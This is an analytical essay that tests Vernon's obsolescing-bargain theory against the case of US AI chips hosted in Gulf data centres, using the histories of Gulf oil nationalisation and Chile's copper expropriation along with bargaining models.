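# The obsolescing bargain and leverage over AI chips hosted in the Gulf

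## The theory of the obsolescing bargain

The obsolescing bargain is a theory of how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the government of the country where it invests. Before the company commits its money, it can still go elsewhere, so the government has to offer it attractive terms. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it cannot leave without losing most of its money, so the government can ask for better terms than it first accepted. The theory is named for the way the original bargain becomes obsolete as the government gains power. The economist Raymond Vernon set it out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars used it to explain why so many developing countries nationalised foreign oil and mining companies in the 1970s.

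The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are now host states for AI data centres. The most valuable things inside are accelerators, chips built for the heavy parallel computation that trains and runs AI models. The leading ones come from US firms, and shipping them to the Gulf requires an export licence from the US Commerce Department. If a data centre resembles an oil field, the Gulf governments should gain leverage (the ability to win better terms by credibly threatening to withhold or take something the other side needs) as the buildings fill up. One reason to doubt the resemblance is that a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, while an oil field can produce for decades, and the chip's replacement comes from the same suppliers under the same export law.

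The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects "asymmetric interdependence" between the United States and the Gulf states if computing power comes to matter as much as oil. *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the United States as relying on the Gulf to expand AI capacity quickly, and the Gulf states as relying on the United States for the high-end technology in their plans to diversify away from oil. Vernon's theory is about how such a balance changes over time, which this description does not cover.

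### How the bargain shifts

Vernon began with a mismatch between multinational companies and states. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000), a review of his three main books on the subject, explains that a multinational pursues profit, operates across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state pursues economic, social and political aims inside its own borders and answers to its citizens. Each has something the other wants. Vernon thought friction between them was inevitable, and the obsolescing bargain was the form it took in natural resources.

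The core of the idea is slightly older. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, trace it to the economist Charles Kindleberger and his lectures published as *American business abroad* (1969). Kindleberger treated the company and the host state as a bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer, where neither can easily replace the other. Both gain from a deal but disagree about how to divide the gain, and the division depends on their relative power, which changes over time. His account did not consider politics inside the host country.

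*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a later paper by the international business scholars Eden, Lenway and Schuler, sets out the steps most fully. A government has copper or oil in the ground but lacks the capital and skill to extract it. A company that has both can usually choose among several countries, so the government offers generous terms, such as low taxes, to attract it. Once the company has built a mine shaft or a pipeline, it cannot move it to another country, and the government can hold those assets hostage.

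Over the following years, the government grows less satisfied with the deal, especially when the project earns far more than anyone expected and the profits leave the country. Meanwhile, local engineers and managers learn the business, and local firms appear that could take it over. Once the government judges that the company takes more from the country than it brings, it asks for better terms. Its demands may start with higher taxes and end with full ownership. In his last book, Vernon summed up a host government's attitude at this stage with the question "What have you done for me lately?" The Gulf's own oil concessions followed this pattern in the 1970s.

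This can happen even when the contract is well drafted and the government is not unusually hostile. Bhaumik and colleagues observe that even governments actively seeking foreign investment may be tempted to reopen a deal, but that doing so in bad faith damages their reputation with other investors. The paper's example is the attempt to renegotiate the contract for the Dabhol power station in India, built by the US company Enron. Reputational damage is often the only thing that holds a government back, and in formal models of expropriation the government weighs it against the value of what it could seize.

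### The conditions for the shift

The sequence depends mainly on four features that the oil and copper industries happened to have in the 1960s.

For a bargain to obsolesce, the assets have to be sunk and long-lived. An investment is sunk when the owner cannot move it, resell it or use it elsewhere without a large loss. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) argues that bargains in manufacturing are less likely to decay partly because the investments tend to be smaller and more mobile. Long life matters just as much, though writers on oil rarely had to say so. A government that takes over an oil field with thirty years of production left gains thirty years of income. If an asset will be worth little in three years, the leverage a government gets from holding it shrinks quickly.

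The host also has to be able to learn the technology, or hire people who know it. Eden and colleagues say local firms can eventually replace the foreign one only if all the resources and capabilities needed to make the product exist in the host country. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, reached a similar view from statistical tests outside the resource industries. Power may shift to the host when the technology is mature and the industry is not tightly integrated across borders. When the technology keeps changing, the company loses bargaining power very slowly and may even gain it.

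According to Kobrin, Vernon acknowledged in *Sovereignty at Bay* that companies regained their initial advantage when an industry became more technology-intensive or its efficient scale expanded. As oil production moved into deep and difficult water, and ageing fields needed more elaborate methods to yield their remaining oil, the international companies won back at least some of the bargaining power they had lost. So even in the industry that best fits the theory, technology could reverse the shift in bargaining power toward host countries.

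The host government's leverage also depends on who buys the output. A government that takes over an oil field can sell the crude to many customers, but if it takes over a factory that makes one component for a single car company's assembly lines abroad, its only customer is the former owner. Kobrin treats access to such an integrated network both as something valuable that the company brings and as a limit on what the host can do to the company.

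The last condition is that the project needs little further investment. Eden and Molot write that the bargain need not decay if the company can offer the host a stream of new investments, because the company then has something to withhold long after it has built the first plant. Chips look least like oil on this condition. Computing clusters need new chips, spare parts, software and technical support, both to keep running and to keep up with competitors. The comparison is less clear on the other three conditions. Money spent on a data centre's buildings, substations and cooling plant is about as sunk as money spent on a refinery. The chips are harder to compare with oil assets, because their owner could in principle fly them out of the country and they lose value wherever they are.

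### Hold-up and outside options

Economists call the investor's problem hold-up. One party makes a sunk investment, and its partner then demands better terms. How much the partner can extract depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side would get from its next best alternative if the deal broke down.

A power station beside a coal mine shows both ideas. Suppose the station and the mine together produce 100 a year. Before building, the station's owner could earn 50 by putting the same money into another site, and the mine could earn 10 by selling its coal to others. Working together therefore gives them a surplus of 40 over what they could earn separately. If they split the surplus equally, the station's owner gets 70 and the mine gets 30.

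Now suppose the owner builds the station, which cannot move, and no other coal can reach it at a price it could pay. The owner's outside option has dropped from 50 to nothing. The surplus over the outside options is now 90, and an equal split gives the owner 45 and the mine 55. The coal and the electricity are the same as before, but the mine can now reopen the price and take 25 more a year, leaving the owner with less than the 50 available at the other site. An owner who foresees this will refuse to build or will insist on protection first. According to Scientific American, the economist Oliver Williamson found that as alternative suppliers become more distant and costly, contracts between such partners grow longer and more complex, and the plant and the mine become likely to belong to a single company.

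The rule of equal division comes from the mathematician John Nash, and Bhaumik and colleagues apply it to companies and host states. Write X₁ and X₂ for what the company and the state receive, and D₁ and D₂ for their outside options. The Nash solution is the division that makes the product

(X₁ − D₁)(X₂ − D₂)

as large as possible. When the two are dividing a fixed total T, that gives the company

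X₁ = D₁ + (T − D₁ − D₂)/2

and the state the rest. Each extra unit in the company's outside option raises its share by half a unit, and each extra unit in the state's outside option lowers it by half. In this model leverage comes entirely from the alternatives. Earlier work on bargaining between companies and states had usually set the outside options to zero and put all the difference in power into a single number, which told readers who was stronger without telling them why.

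Equal division is a convenient assumption. In *Outside Options*, Muthoo (2009) discusses an academic economist who negotiates pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The first university must at least match that offer. Whether the offer raises pay further depends on the bargaining model, and in some models a poor offer has no effect because the economist would never take it. Similarly, a government that advertises a second supplier may gain no leverage if that supplier is a poor alternative.

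What counts as a good alternative also depends on what a government wants. Bhaumik and colleagues write the state's objective as

U = a·Σuᵢ + (1 − a)·PB

where Σuᵢ is the welfare of all its citizens added together, PB stands for the private benefits of the ruling elite and the groups it depends on, and the weight a runs from 0 to 1. A government with a low a may prefer a domestic company to a more capable foreign one, because the domestic company's profits go to its supporters. In general a is higher in democracies, but the three economists add that some autocracies give real weight to the general welfare. The formula is crude. It does explain why a national champion can serve as a host's outside option even when it does the job less well.

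### The political bargaining model

By the early 2000s most scholars of international business thought the theory was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues give several reasons. Many case studies had found that foreign companies kept their terms for years. Few governments still screened foreign investors, so there was little bargaining over entry left to study, apart from cities competing with subsidies for the same plant. Governments had gone from restricting foreign investors to courting them, and academics had come to describe their relationship with companies as cooperative.

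The law had also changed. Governments could once easily reopen a contract when resource prices rose or a discovery proved unexpectedly rich. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that they can no longer do this easily, because international investment agreements protect investors who do not want to renegotiate, and that governments must therefore get the first contract right. In Eden's account of Vernon's last book, published in 1998, however, Vernon considered treaties fragile, with few real promises and little to stop governments from breaching them, and he expected the calm of the 1990s to end. Eden and colleagues thought events were already supporting his view, because Russia and Venezuela had recently retaliated against foreign companies.

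In response, they rebuilt the theory as a "political bargaining model". They kept Vernon's analysis of each party's goals, resources and constraints, but dropped the assumptions that the main bargain happens at entry and that it then decays in one direction. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, standards, trade rules and anything else that affects the industry. Several companies with different interests may take part, and their goals may conflict with the government's, overlap with them, or simply differ.

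In this model, a party has power when it can withhold something the other party wants. A resource gives its owner more potential power when the other party wants it more, whatever the owner thinks it is worth, and when it is scarce and hard to copy. Constraints determine how much of that power a party can use. A government short of foreign currency may be unable to risk a confrontation. Existing commitments, such as a company's earlier contract, also limit what either party can agree to next. Older studies measured success by the percentage of a subsidiary that the foreign company still owned, while Eden and colleagues ask which party came closest to achieving its goals. They keep the obsolescing bargain as a special case, which they call useful but rare.

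The political bargaining model is more realistic, but almost any outcome fits it, because it allows power to move either way depending on goals, resources and constraints. Vernon's version is the better hypothesis to test because it makes a prediction that can fail, namely that terms should move in the host's favor once the foreign side has sunk its money. When that prediction fails, the political bargaining model is a guide to where to look for the reason.

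Eden and colleagues describe a refinement that helps in testing the theory. The business scholar Vachani, who studied nationalisations in India, distinguished success in a single negotiation from the trend over several, and the two can have different causes. One good deal for a Gulf government, or one shipment blocked by a US administration, therefore does not show that leverage is shifting toward that side.

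### The investor's home government

Vernon's bargain has two parties, a company and a host state, and the company's home government has a background role. Eden and Molot add a second wave of foreign companies as a third party, but they count home governments among the external forces that can also affect the result.

When home governments appear in this literature, they mostly help their companies. Eden and colleagues describe political scientist Barbara Jenkins's study of Canada's National Energy Program, which foreign oil companies defeated by enlisting the US government, moving their drilling rigs out of Canada and cancelling new investment. Because the rigs could be moved, Canada had never had leverage over that part of the companies' capital. Bhaumik and colleagues mention a quieter method, in which the home government uses aid and development projects to make hold-up less likely. Ramamurti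 (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, declared the two-party model obsolete. In his account, the host and home governments bargain first, directly or through international institutions, and the rules they agree on shape what any single company can negotiate.

To apply to chips, the theory must account for a home government with aims of its own. Kindleberger had already considered the possibility that a government would use its companies abroad for national purposes, and noted that a large or rich country can put strong pressure on any company. Vernon asked in 1981 what states proposed to do about companies on their soil that served as "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". In the chip trade, the US government exerts this influence through export licences. Even when a US company and a Gulf buyer both want a sale, they must wait for a decision in Washington.

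Speaking of the US side as a single bargainer can therefore mislead. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, ranks export controls on key semiconductor technologies as the strongest US instrument for influencing AI development abroad. It adds that the controls conflict with the aim of selling US products to the world and can cost the companies revenue. The controls matter most where a US company does not run the data centre, because the US government has few other legal means there. The review estimates that such data centres make up 52% of the data centre value it examined.

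*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind the most advanced AI is under US or Chinese control. For almost every other country, including the host, continued access depends on both the commercial decisions of foreign firms and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments. Investment treaties offer the host little help, because they protect investors against the host and do not generally oblige the investor's home government to approve an export.

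The US bargaining position can also weaken over time. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* warns that foreign buyers may eventually adopt substitute technologies or rearrange their supply chains to escape US rules. This is the learning process Vernon described, except that the host learns to do without a supplier instead of an operator.

### Three questions for each deal

Applying the theory to a particular chip deal requires identifying what each party has sunk into it. In the classic case, the foreign company makes the sunk investment and the host gains leverage over it. Bhaumik and colleagues allow for both parties to make investments that are worth much less outside the deal. A Gulf state that pays for the power plants, the buildings and perhaps the chips is also exposed to hold-up, which whoever controls the next shipment of chips can exploit.

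The next consideration is what each side must keep supplying. A producing oil field needs maintenance and customers. A chip cluster needs foreign inputs such as replacement hardware, software updates and technical support, while the host provides things such as electricity and payments. It matters how quickly stopping each of these would cause harm, and to whom.

Finally, each side's leverage depends on its alternatives to the deal. The host's alternatives are other suppliers, older chips, or a domestic company able to run the site alone. A US firm's are other locations with enough power and other customers with enough money. The US government may judge its alternatives differently, since it may accept a commercial loss that no company would choose, and it may also fear that a refusal will send the buyer to China.

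## Oil concessions in the Gulf: how host states took control

In May 1933 Saudi Arabia granted Standard Oil of California a sixty-year exclusive right to look for oil in the east of the country. By 1980 the Saudi government had agreed to buy the last shares in the company that held the concession, and the former owners had become its customers and contractors. Few cases fit Vernon's theory better, but the shift took nearly fifty years, and the government owned none of the company for the first forty.

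### The concession and the equal split

*Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a report by Senator Frank Church's subcommittee on multinational corporations, describes the concession as one of the oil industry's more daring investments. Standard Oil of California soon needed more capital and more outlets for its oil, so it took in Texaco as a partner in 1936. In the late 1940s, the companies later named Exxon and Mobil bought a combined 40% of the venture, by then called the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco).

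The king started asking for more money soon after the first exports in 1939. The war had cut his income from royalties and pilgrims, and in 1940 Aramco advanced him almost $3 million against future royalties. In January 1941 he demanded another $6 million. The owners had spent heavily and earned little in return, so they asked the US government for help, and it ended up financing the kingdom. In 1943 the US government also tried to buy all of Aramco, and later offered to accept a third of it, but the owners refused.

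At the end of 1950 Aramco agreed to give the Saudi government half of its profits, which came to $180 million that year before royalties. Time magazine described the deal as the most generous in the history of Middle Eastern oil. The US government let Aramco's owners set the payments against their US tax, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost.

The price of oil then hardly changed for years. According to Aramco's official history, *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024), a barrel cost $1.80 in 1970, almost exactly what it had cost a decade earlier, so inflation had reduced what each barrel was worth to the government. Aramco's wells, pipelines and terminals were as immovable then as they were later, so sunk investment alone evidently did not give the host much leverage.

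### Iran's nationalisation and the boycott

Iran had already tried to move faster. Its oil belonged to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, in which the British government held 51%. Under a 1933 agreement, Iran received four shillings for each ton of oil plus a sum equal to 20% of the company's ordinary dividend. Abdelrehim and Toms (2017), in *The obsolescing bargain model and oil*, calculated from the company's annual reports that Iran typically received less than 30% of the profits in the years after 1933, and that its share fell to new lows after 1945. Profits rose from £7.3 million in 1941 to £48.5 million in 1949, but the fixed payment per ton did not rise with the oil price, and the company's executives set the dividend. They also controlled the accounts and the technical posts. Abdelrehim and Toms argue that this control strengthened the company for a while, before its position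 suddenly collapsed.

In March 1951 the Iranian parliament voted unanimously to nationalise the oil industry. Mohammad Mossadeq, who had campaigned for nationalisation, was prime minister by May. Iran now held the oil fields and the refinery at Abadan. According to History Today's *The Iranian Oil Fields are Nationalised*, the business came to a standstill when the British staff who ran the refinery left.

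Selling the oil was even harder. The major oil companies refused to take it and supplied their European customers from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. Smaller buyers could not replace them because only the majors had enough tankers to move large volumes, as US Secretary of State Dean Acheson observed in 1952. BP also placed notices in the world's leading newspapers threatening to sue anyone who bought the oil. It sued over a cargo aboard the ship Rose Mary, and a British court in Aden ruled that the oil still belonged to BP.

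Howard Page, an Exxon executive, later told Church's subcommittee that there had been no boycott. He said Exxon had not bought Iranian oil before and so had no reason to start. In its report, the subcommittee accepted this as largely correct, but added that Exxon had signed a contract to begin buying oil in 1952 from either Iran or Kuwait, at BP's choice. Exxon also held concessions in other countries and did not want to reward a government for taking one. Each major had a similar reason not to buy Iranian oil, whether or not they coordinated.

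The Iranian government was in financial crisis when a coup backed by the United States and Britain removed Mossadeq in August 1953. The coup helped settle the dispute, but the boycott had already left Iran with no good alternative to a deal. In 1954 a consortium of foreign companies took over production and sales, with BP holding 40%, US companies 40%, Shell 14% and a French company 6%. Iran was to receive half the profits, about what Saudi Arabia had obtained four years earlier without nationalizing its oil.

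### The market turns

The companies had beaten Iran by replacing its oil with oil from its neighbours, but by the early 1970s they could no longer do that. In late 1969 Aramco's owners submitted their orders for the next two years, and the totals were so high that the manager adding them up called each company to check. In 1972 industry experts estimated the margin between world supply and demand at only about half a million barrels. According to Time, the eleven members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, then produced 90% of the world's exported oil.

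Libya exploited this first. In 1970 it limited foreign companies' production, and in September Occidental, an independent US company that depended heavily on Libyan crude, agreed to pay more. The majors had oil elsewhere and could have held out longer, but they followed once Occidental settled. In February 1971 the Gulf producers won a rise of 35 cents a barrel for light crude and an increase in their share of profits from 50% to 55%.

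Host states then used each success as the starting point for the next demand. The State Department's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* calls this "leapfrogging" and gives the example of Iran, which asked to revise its recent agreement after the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, claimed to have negotiated one four times better.

New buyers and partners gave the producers another option. In the autumn of 1972 the Italian company ENI accepted an equal partnership with Libya, with compensation based on the depreciated value of the assets, and Libya immediately demanded the same from a US company. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* reported that autumn that companies whose fields Iraq had nationalised would continue to refrain from suing the buyers of that oil. They could still take the kind of legal action they had used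 against Iran, but had less to gain from it. A government also needed money to withstand a dispute. Libya had more than $3 billion in foreign reserves, while Iraq had been living under austerity since nationalising the fields.

OPEC's effect is hard to separate from that of the tight market. OPEC was founded in 1960, and McMurray writes that it had little to show for its first decade. That suggests coordination became valuable mainly once buyers had no other suppliers to turn to. Yamani worried that if every government nationalised its oil and sold it separately, they might undercut one another and bring down the price.

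### From a quarter to the whole of Aramco

Yamani's answer was "participation", under which governments would buy into the concessions and leave the companies' sales networks in place. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi signed the agreement on 20 December 1972. The dates and shares below come from McMurray. The first payment comes from the Financial Times report *Abu Dhabi to pay* (Johns, 1973), and the last from *Saudi Arabia's Aramco takeover* (Arab News, 2020).

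| Step | Saudi share of Aramco | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1973 | None | None |
| Participation takes effect, 1 January 1973 | 25% | Close to $500 million |
| Majority stake, 1974 | 60% | McMurray's account gives no price |
| Full purchase, announced in 1979 and signed in 1980, backdated to 1976 | 100% | Never disclosed; reported at around $2 billion |

The first payment followed a formula called "updated book value", based on what the companies had spent on equipment rather than what the oil was worth. By Johns's figures, Kuwait owed $150 million for a quarter of an operation producing nearly 150 million tons a year, while Abu Dhabi owed $152 million for a quarter of two operations that together produced about a third as much. Kuwait paid less per ton because the companies there had invested less relative to output, and much earlier. Abu Dhabi expected the extra income from its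 stake to cover the cost in about two years.

Irwin told Nixon that the compensation was neither generous nor confiscatory, and that the companies had done as well as they could with "limited negotiating leverage". The plan to raise the Saudi share to 51% by 1982 lasted less than a year.

The Saudi government controlled Aramco well before it owned most of the shares. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers and Iran raised the posted price of oil by 70% without the companies' consent. The Arab producers also cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. Aramco was still 75% American-owned, but it carried out the embargo against its owners' country. Its chief executive, Frank Jungers, later said that the alternative was complete nationalisation. Time's *OIL* concluded that the US companies had lost control over every phase of Aramco's operations.

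By January 1974 a barrel of Saudi light crude cost $11.65, up from $3.01 three months earlier. Kuwait had announced that it would take 60% of its oil company, and Saudi Arabia took 60% of Aramco the same year. By the end of 1974, Time's *FAISAL AND OIL Driving Toward a New World Order* reported that Aramco's partners had agreed to sell their remaining 40% for $2 billion, less than Saudi Arabia earned from oil in a month. The final agreement took about five more years.

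The owners sold under a threat that both sides understood, though the transition was calmer than Iran's. McMurray calls it the smoothest transition to national ownership the world had seen, but he was writing an official history and had reason to emphasize the goodwill.

### What the companies could still offer

The Saudi government took a stake in Aramco before many Saudis held management jobs there. That order is closer to the reverse of Vernon's account, in which local people learn the business and the host then demands more. Saudis made up 82% of the workforce in 1971, but a year later they held only 12% of management jobs and ran four of the 44 departments. Jungers sped up their promotion partly because the government had become a shareholder. Saudis held 46% of supervisory posts by 1976 and nearly 62% by 1984, when Ali Al-Naimi became the company's first Saudi president. The government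 could take ownership first because Saudis could learn the technology and the oil would still be there when they had.

In the meantime, the Saudi government still relied on Aramco's old owners, which did the company's most advanced exploration and engineering work at their own sites in the United States and Europe until the early 1980s. The government retained Aramco to run the business on its behalf for several years after the purchase. In 1975 it also asked Aramco to build a system to collect the natural gas that was being burned off at oil wells, at an estimated cost of $12 billion to $14 billion. The owners expected little profit from the project but agreed because the government was paying.

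The companies' other asset was their customers. Time's *OIL* noted that Aramco left the shipping and marketing of its oil to its owners. The owners, in turn, badly needed the crude. In *Exxon Corporation v. Commissioner* (1993), the U.S. Tax Court found that Saudi oil made up about half of Exxon's international supply from 1977 to 1981. In the last three of those years, Exxon bought more than 97% of its Saudi oil through Aramco, at prices below those for similar oil from elsewhere.

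But access came with conditions. According to the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, a Saudi order of January 1979 barred Aramco's partners from reselling the crude above the official price. In December 1980 Exxon signed a contract that entitled it to extra crude in return for investing in a Saudi chemical plant. Eden and Molot's point about a stream of new investments applies here, because Exxon still had something the government wanted.

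### Abu Dhabi's minority partners

Abu Dhabi began with the same 25% stake but stopped at 60%. Its oil industry was younger than its neighbours' and riskier to develop, so it had little choice but to leave foreign companies a large role. BP, Shell, Total and ExxonMobil each kept 9.5% of the main onshore concession, and Abu Dhabi obtained their skills cheaply. According to MEES, an energy newsletter, the companies earned about $1 a barrel, which it judged less than satisfactory, and could count the reserves as their own in their accounts.

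The concession expired in January 2014 after 75 years, and the state oil company, ADNOC, became sole owner. The contract no longer required ADNOC to keep its foreign partners, but The National's *End of Abu Dhabi’s oil concession nigh but partners to stay on* reported that the four majors would retain staff in the operating company and continue buying the same volumes of oil while ADNOC chose new partners.

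ADNOC then sold 40% again, to a different mix of companies. Total and BP took 10% each, a Japanese company 5%, a South Korean one 3% and two Chinese companies the remaining 12%. S&P Global (2017) said the choice balanced the Western majors' technical contribution with Abu Dhabi's interest in closer ties with Asia, where the buyers were. BP, for example, agreed to send up to 50 technical staff and to lead work on one group of fields, according to MEED, a Middle East business magazine.

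Abu Dhabi also wanted money. ADNOC's *Concession entry valued at AED 3.3 billion* (2017) announced that CEFC China Energy had paid $888 million for a 40-year, 4% stake in one concession. In 1973, Abu Dhabi had paid the foreign companies a similar amount, $152 million or roughly $840 million in 2017 prices, for 25% of both its concessions.

### Oil fields and data centres

Most of an oil field's value was in the ground before any foreign company arrived. When Kuwait and Saudi Arabia paid book value for wells and pipelines, they gained control of oil worth many times more. A government that took over a data centre full of AI chips would get equipment that ages quickly and no comparable resource. It therefore could not take ownership first and spend a decade learning the business, as Saudi Arabia did.

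Oil equipment also came from many places. During the 1970s boom, Aramco had plants designed in London and The Hague, bought a tanker in Nagasaki, towed in housing barges from Singapore and Japan, and booked the entire yearly output of some pump makers. A Gulf state buying leading AI accelerators has far fewer suppliers to choose from.

The Gulf states also have nothing like the hold over AI hosting that OPEC has over oil. An AI company that dislikes the terms in Abu Dhabi can look for land and electricity in Texas or Norway. A host that seized a cluster might also face a problem like Iran's after it nationalized its oil in 1951. Customers with business in the United States would have to weigh the legal risk of renting the seized chips, much as buyers of Iranian oil had to after the Rose Mary case.

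The land, power supply and buildings are much more like oil assets. The investment in them is sunk, and a power plant also lasts for decades, local engineers can learn to run it, and companies from many countries can build one. Some of Saudi Arabia's power supply grew directly out of the oil industry. Aramco built the gas system that supplies fuel for power stations, and in the late 1970s it joined 26 local electricity firms in the Eastern Province into a single grid. A foreign company that pays for a power plant or a data centre shell in the Gulf is exposed to the host state in roughly the way Aramco's owners were.

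The leverage a host gains from that exposure depends on the market, as it did with oil. When AI companies cannot find enough electricity elsewhere, a site with power already connected is scarce in the way Saudi oil was in 1973. That scarcity can end, as it did for oil when demand fell. In 1982 Aramco shut down the well where commercial oil was first found in Saudi Arabia because of the lower demand, although the well could still produce about 1,800 barrels a day.

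## Copper, cars and airliners: what protects the foreign side

The Gulf states eventually took over their oil industries, but foreign investors elsewhere have sometimes kept their terms for longer or made a takeover damaging for the host. Examples include Chilean copper mines, car plants and other factories in developing countries, and the Western-owned airliners that Russia kept after 2022. In each case, much depended on whether the host could replace what the foreign side still supplied.

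### Copper in Chile

In July 1971 Chile nationalised its large copper mines, and two US companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, lost the most. A comparison of the two by the political scientist Theodore Moran became a standard lesson in how a foreign investor can protect itself. As Eden and colleagues summarise it, Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had built none in Chile and got nothing.

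*Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) finds from surviving Chilean records that Chile's 1971 ruling gave neither Kennecott nor Anaconda any compensation. Kennecott recovered only a loan, because of how it had structured a deal with Chile four years earlier.

Kennecott's mine, El Teniente, was the largest underground copper mine in the world, but Kennecott depended on Chile much less than Anaconda did. Simpson (2011), in *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, a blog post whose figures partly match Moran's, puts El Teniente's share of Kennecott's earnings in the mid-1960s at 13%. Chile's share of Anaconda's earnings was 67%. Between 1945 and 1965, Anaconda invested $347 million in Chile and Kennecott invested $53 million. Moran (1973) reports in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* that Kennecott told the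 Chilean Congress in 1954 that it planned no large new investments, whatever incentives it received. Chileans resented this and became more determined to take over El Teniente as soon as they had the skills to run it.

By then the El Teniente mine needed a large expansion just to maintain its output. Kennecott's managers expected Chile to nationalise the mine eventually, and decided to fund the expansion with outside money. In 1967 the Chilean government bought 51% of El Teniente for $80 million. Kennecott lent the same amount to the new joint company, and the Chilean state guaranteed repayment. Fleming (1973), in *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations*, puts the debt at about $93 million with interest, due over fifteen years.

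Most of the remaining money came from lenders who would also lose if Chile broke the deal. By Simpson's account, the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, provided $110 million. Kennecott signed long-term sales contracts with European and Asian customers, then raised $45 million by selling the right to collect the payments to an Italian-led group of banks and a group of Japanese institutions led by Mitsui. It insured its own loan with the US government and insisted that New York law govern the guarantee. Chile also cut the mine's tax rate from over 80% to 44% and let Kennecott manage it for at least ten years. Robert Haldeman, the executive in charge, said the aim was to ensure that nobody could expropriate Kennecott without "upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

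The alliances did not prevent the takeover. Moran writes that while Kennecott was building them, people in Santiago generally expected the next president to be a moderate or a conservative, whom a little foreign pressure might sway. Instead Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the 1970 election, and Congress unanimously approved nationalisation through a constitutional amendment, which also cancelled Kennecott's management contract and the other agreements of the 1960s.

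Chile's formula for compensation started from each mine's book value, meaning the value of its assets in the company's accounts. It subtracted equipment in poor condition, any upward revaluation of the assets since 1964, and "excessive profits", which Allende defined as those above 12% a year since 1955. El Teniente's book value was about $319 million before any deductions, and the deduction for its profits was $410 million. By this formula, El Teniente owed Chile $310 million, and Anaconda's two main mines owed $78 million.

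Kennecott's loan had better protection than its shares. Chile suspended the repayments but agreed in early 1972 to resume them, less $8.6 million that it said the joint company had not invested usefully. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennecott's chairman, Frank Milliken, says Chile decided to pay only after the company took legal action. He had an interest in saying so, but the guarantee gave Kennecott a claim it could pursue outside Chile.

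Moran counted the loan as compensation, at $93 million or more on an investment first worth $69 million, which probably explains the "nearly full" verdict. Kennecott disagreed and still claimed about $178 million for its shares.

The companies received money for the mines only after a military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973. Edwards writes that the new government wanted solid commercial and financial relations with the United States and settled with the companies in 1974. Anaconda got $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, and Kennecott $68 million of $276 million. Even if Chile also repaid the whole $93 million loan, Kennecott's total would be 58% of its claim, against 78% for Anaconda. The comparison is rough, because Anaconda had sold 51% of its main mines in 1969 for notes payable over twelve years, and its settlement probably covered some of that debt. Still, these figures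 give little support to the idea that Kennecott's alliances won it a better price. The alliances did win Kennecott repayment on its loan, and they had allowed it to put little new money at risk.

### What Chile could do without

Neither company had much left to withhold once Chile held the mines. Their departure made mining less profitable, but Chile could mine and sell copper without them. It produced about 712,000 tonnes in 1971, which Moran calculates was 13% more than in the companies' best year, though well below the 1,054,000 tonnes planned under private management. Unit costs rose substantially. A CIA assessment reported a serious loss of technicians and warned that if output ran 20% below plan, Chile could earn some $600 million less between 1971 and 1976 than under the old agreements.

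Anaconda's experience also suggests that new investment protects a company only while the host country still wants more of it, because a company can withhold only what it hasn't yet spent. Anaconda had invested steadily in Chile for twenty years, including in a large new mine in the 1950s, but it got no credit for this in 1971. By then Chile thought it could manage without further investment from Anaconda.

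The US government considered cutting off supplies as well. *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, describes an October 1971 meeting with US companies at which Secretary of State William Rogers raised the idea of an embargo on spare parts. According to a memo by the telephone company ITT, opinion was mixed. Ford's representative said the company would keep supplying parts if Chile provided letters of credit from reputable banks. The government could not count on companies to stop selling to a customer who paid, but with advanced chips it can refuse an export licence.

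Credit was easier for Washington to control. The Export-Import Bank refused to finance Chile's aircraft purchases and later stopped all new loans. But according to the same collection, the International Monetary Fund lent Chile $39.5 million in December 1971 and $42.8 million a year later to offset the fall in the copper price.

A threat can lose its force once a government carries it out. In the early 1960s the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any country that expropriated US property and failed to honour its obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, note that the United States invoked it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several US oil companies. Sri Lanka had already lost the aid, so it responded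 by taking over nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities. The US government gradually weakened the amendment and had in effect dropped it by 1973.

### How the risk affects the price

Investors who expect a takeover ask for more money at the start. Edwards uses this to argue that some of what Chile called excessive profit was really payment for risk. Suppose a company can earn a return r in a safe country. In a riskier one, there is a probability p that the government will expropriate the investment, in which case the company gets back only a fraction β of its value. A company that cares only about the average outcome will then need a return of

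(r + p(1 − β)) / (1 − p(1 − β))

to find the risky country as attractive as the safe one.

Edwards sets r at 11.6%, Kennecott's worldwide profit rate, and assumes a 10% chance of expropriation with half the value recovered. The formula then gives a required return of about 17.5%, not the 22% Edwards reports. If insurance or a guarantee under foreign law raised the fraction recovered from a half to nine-tenths, the required return would fall to about 12.7%. The host can therefore gain from protecting the investor if it does so before the two sides settle the terms. By Edwards's adjusted figures, Kennecott earned an average of 32% a year in Chile, and even a generous allowance for risk leaves much of that return unexplained.

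### Fewer takeovers after 1978

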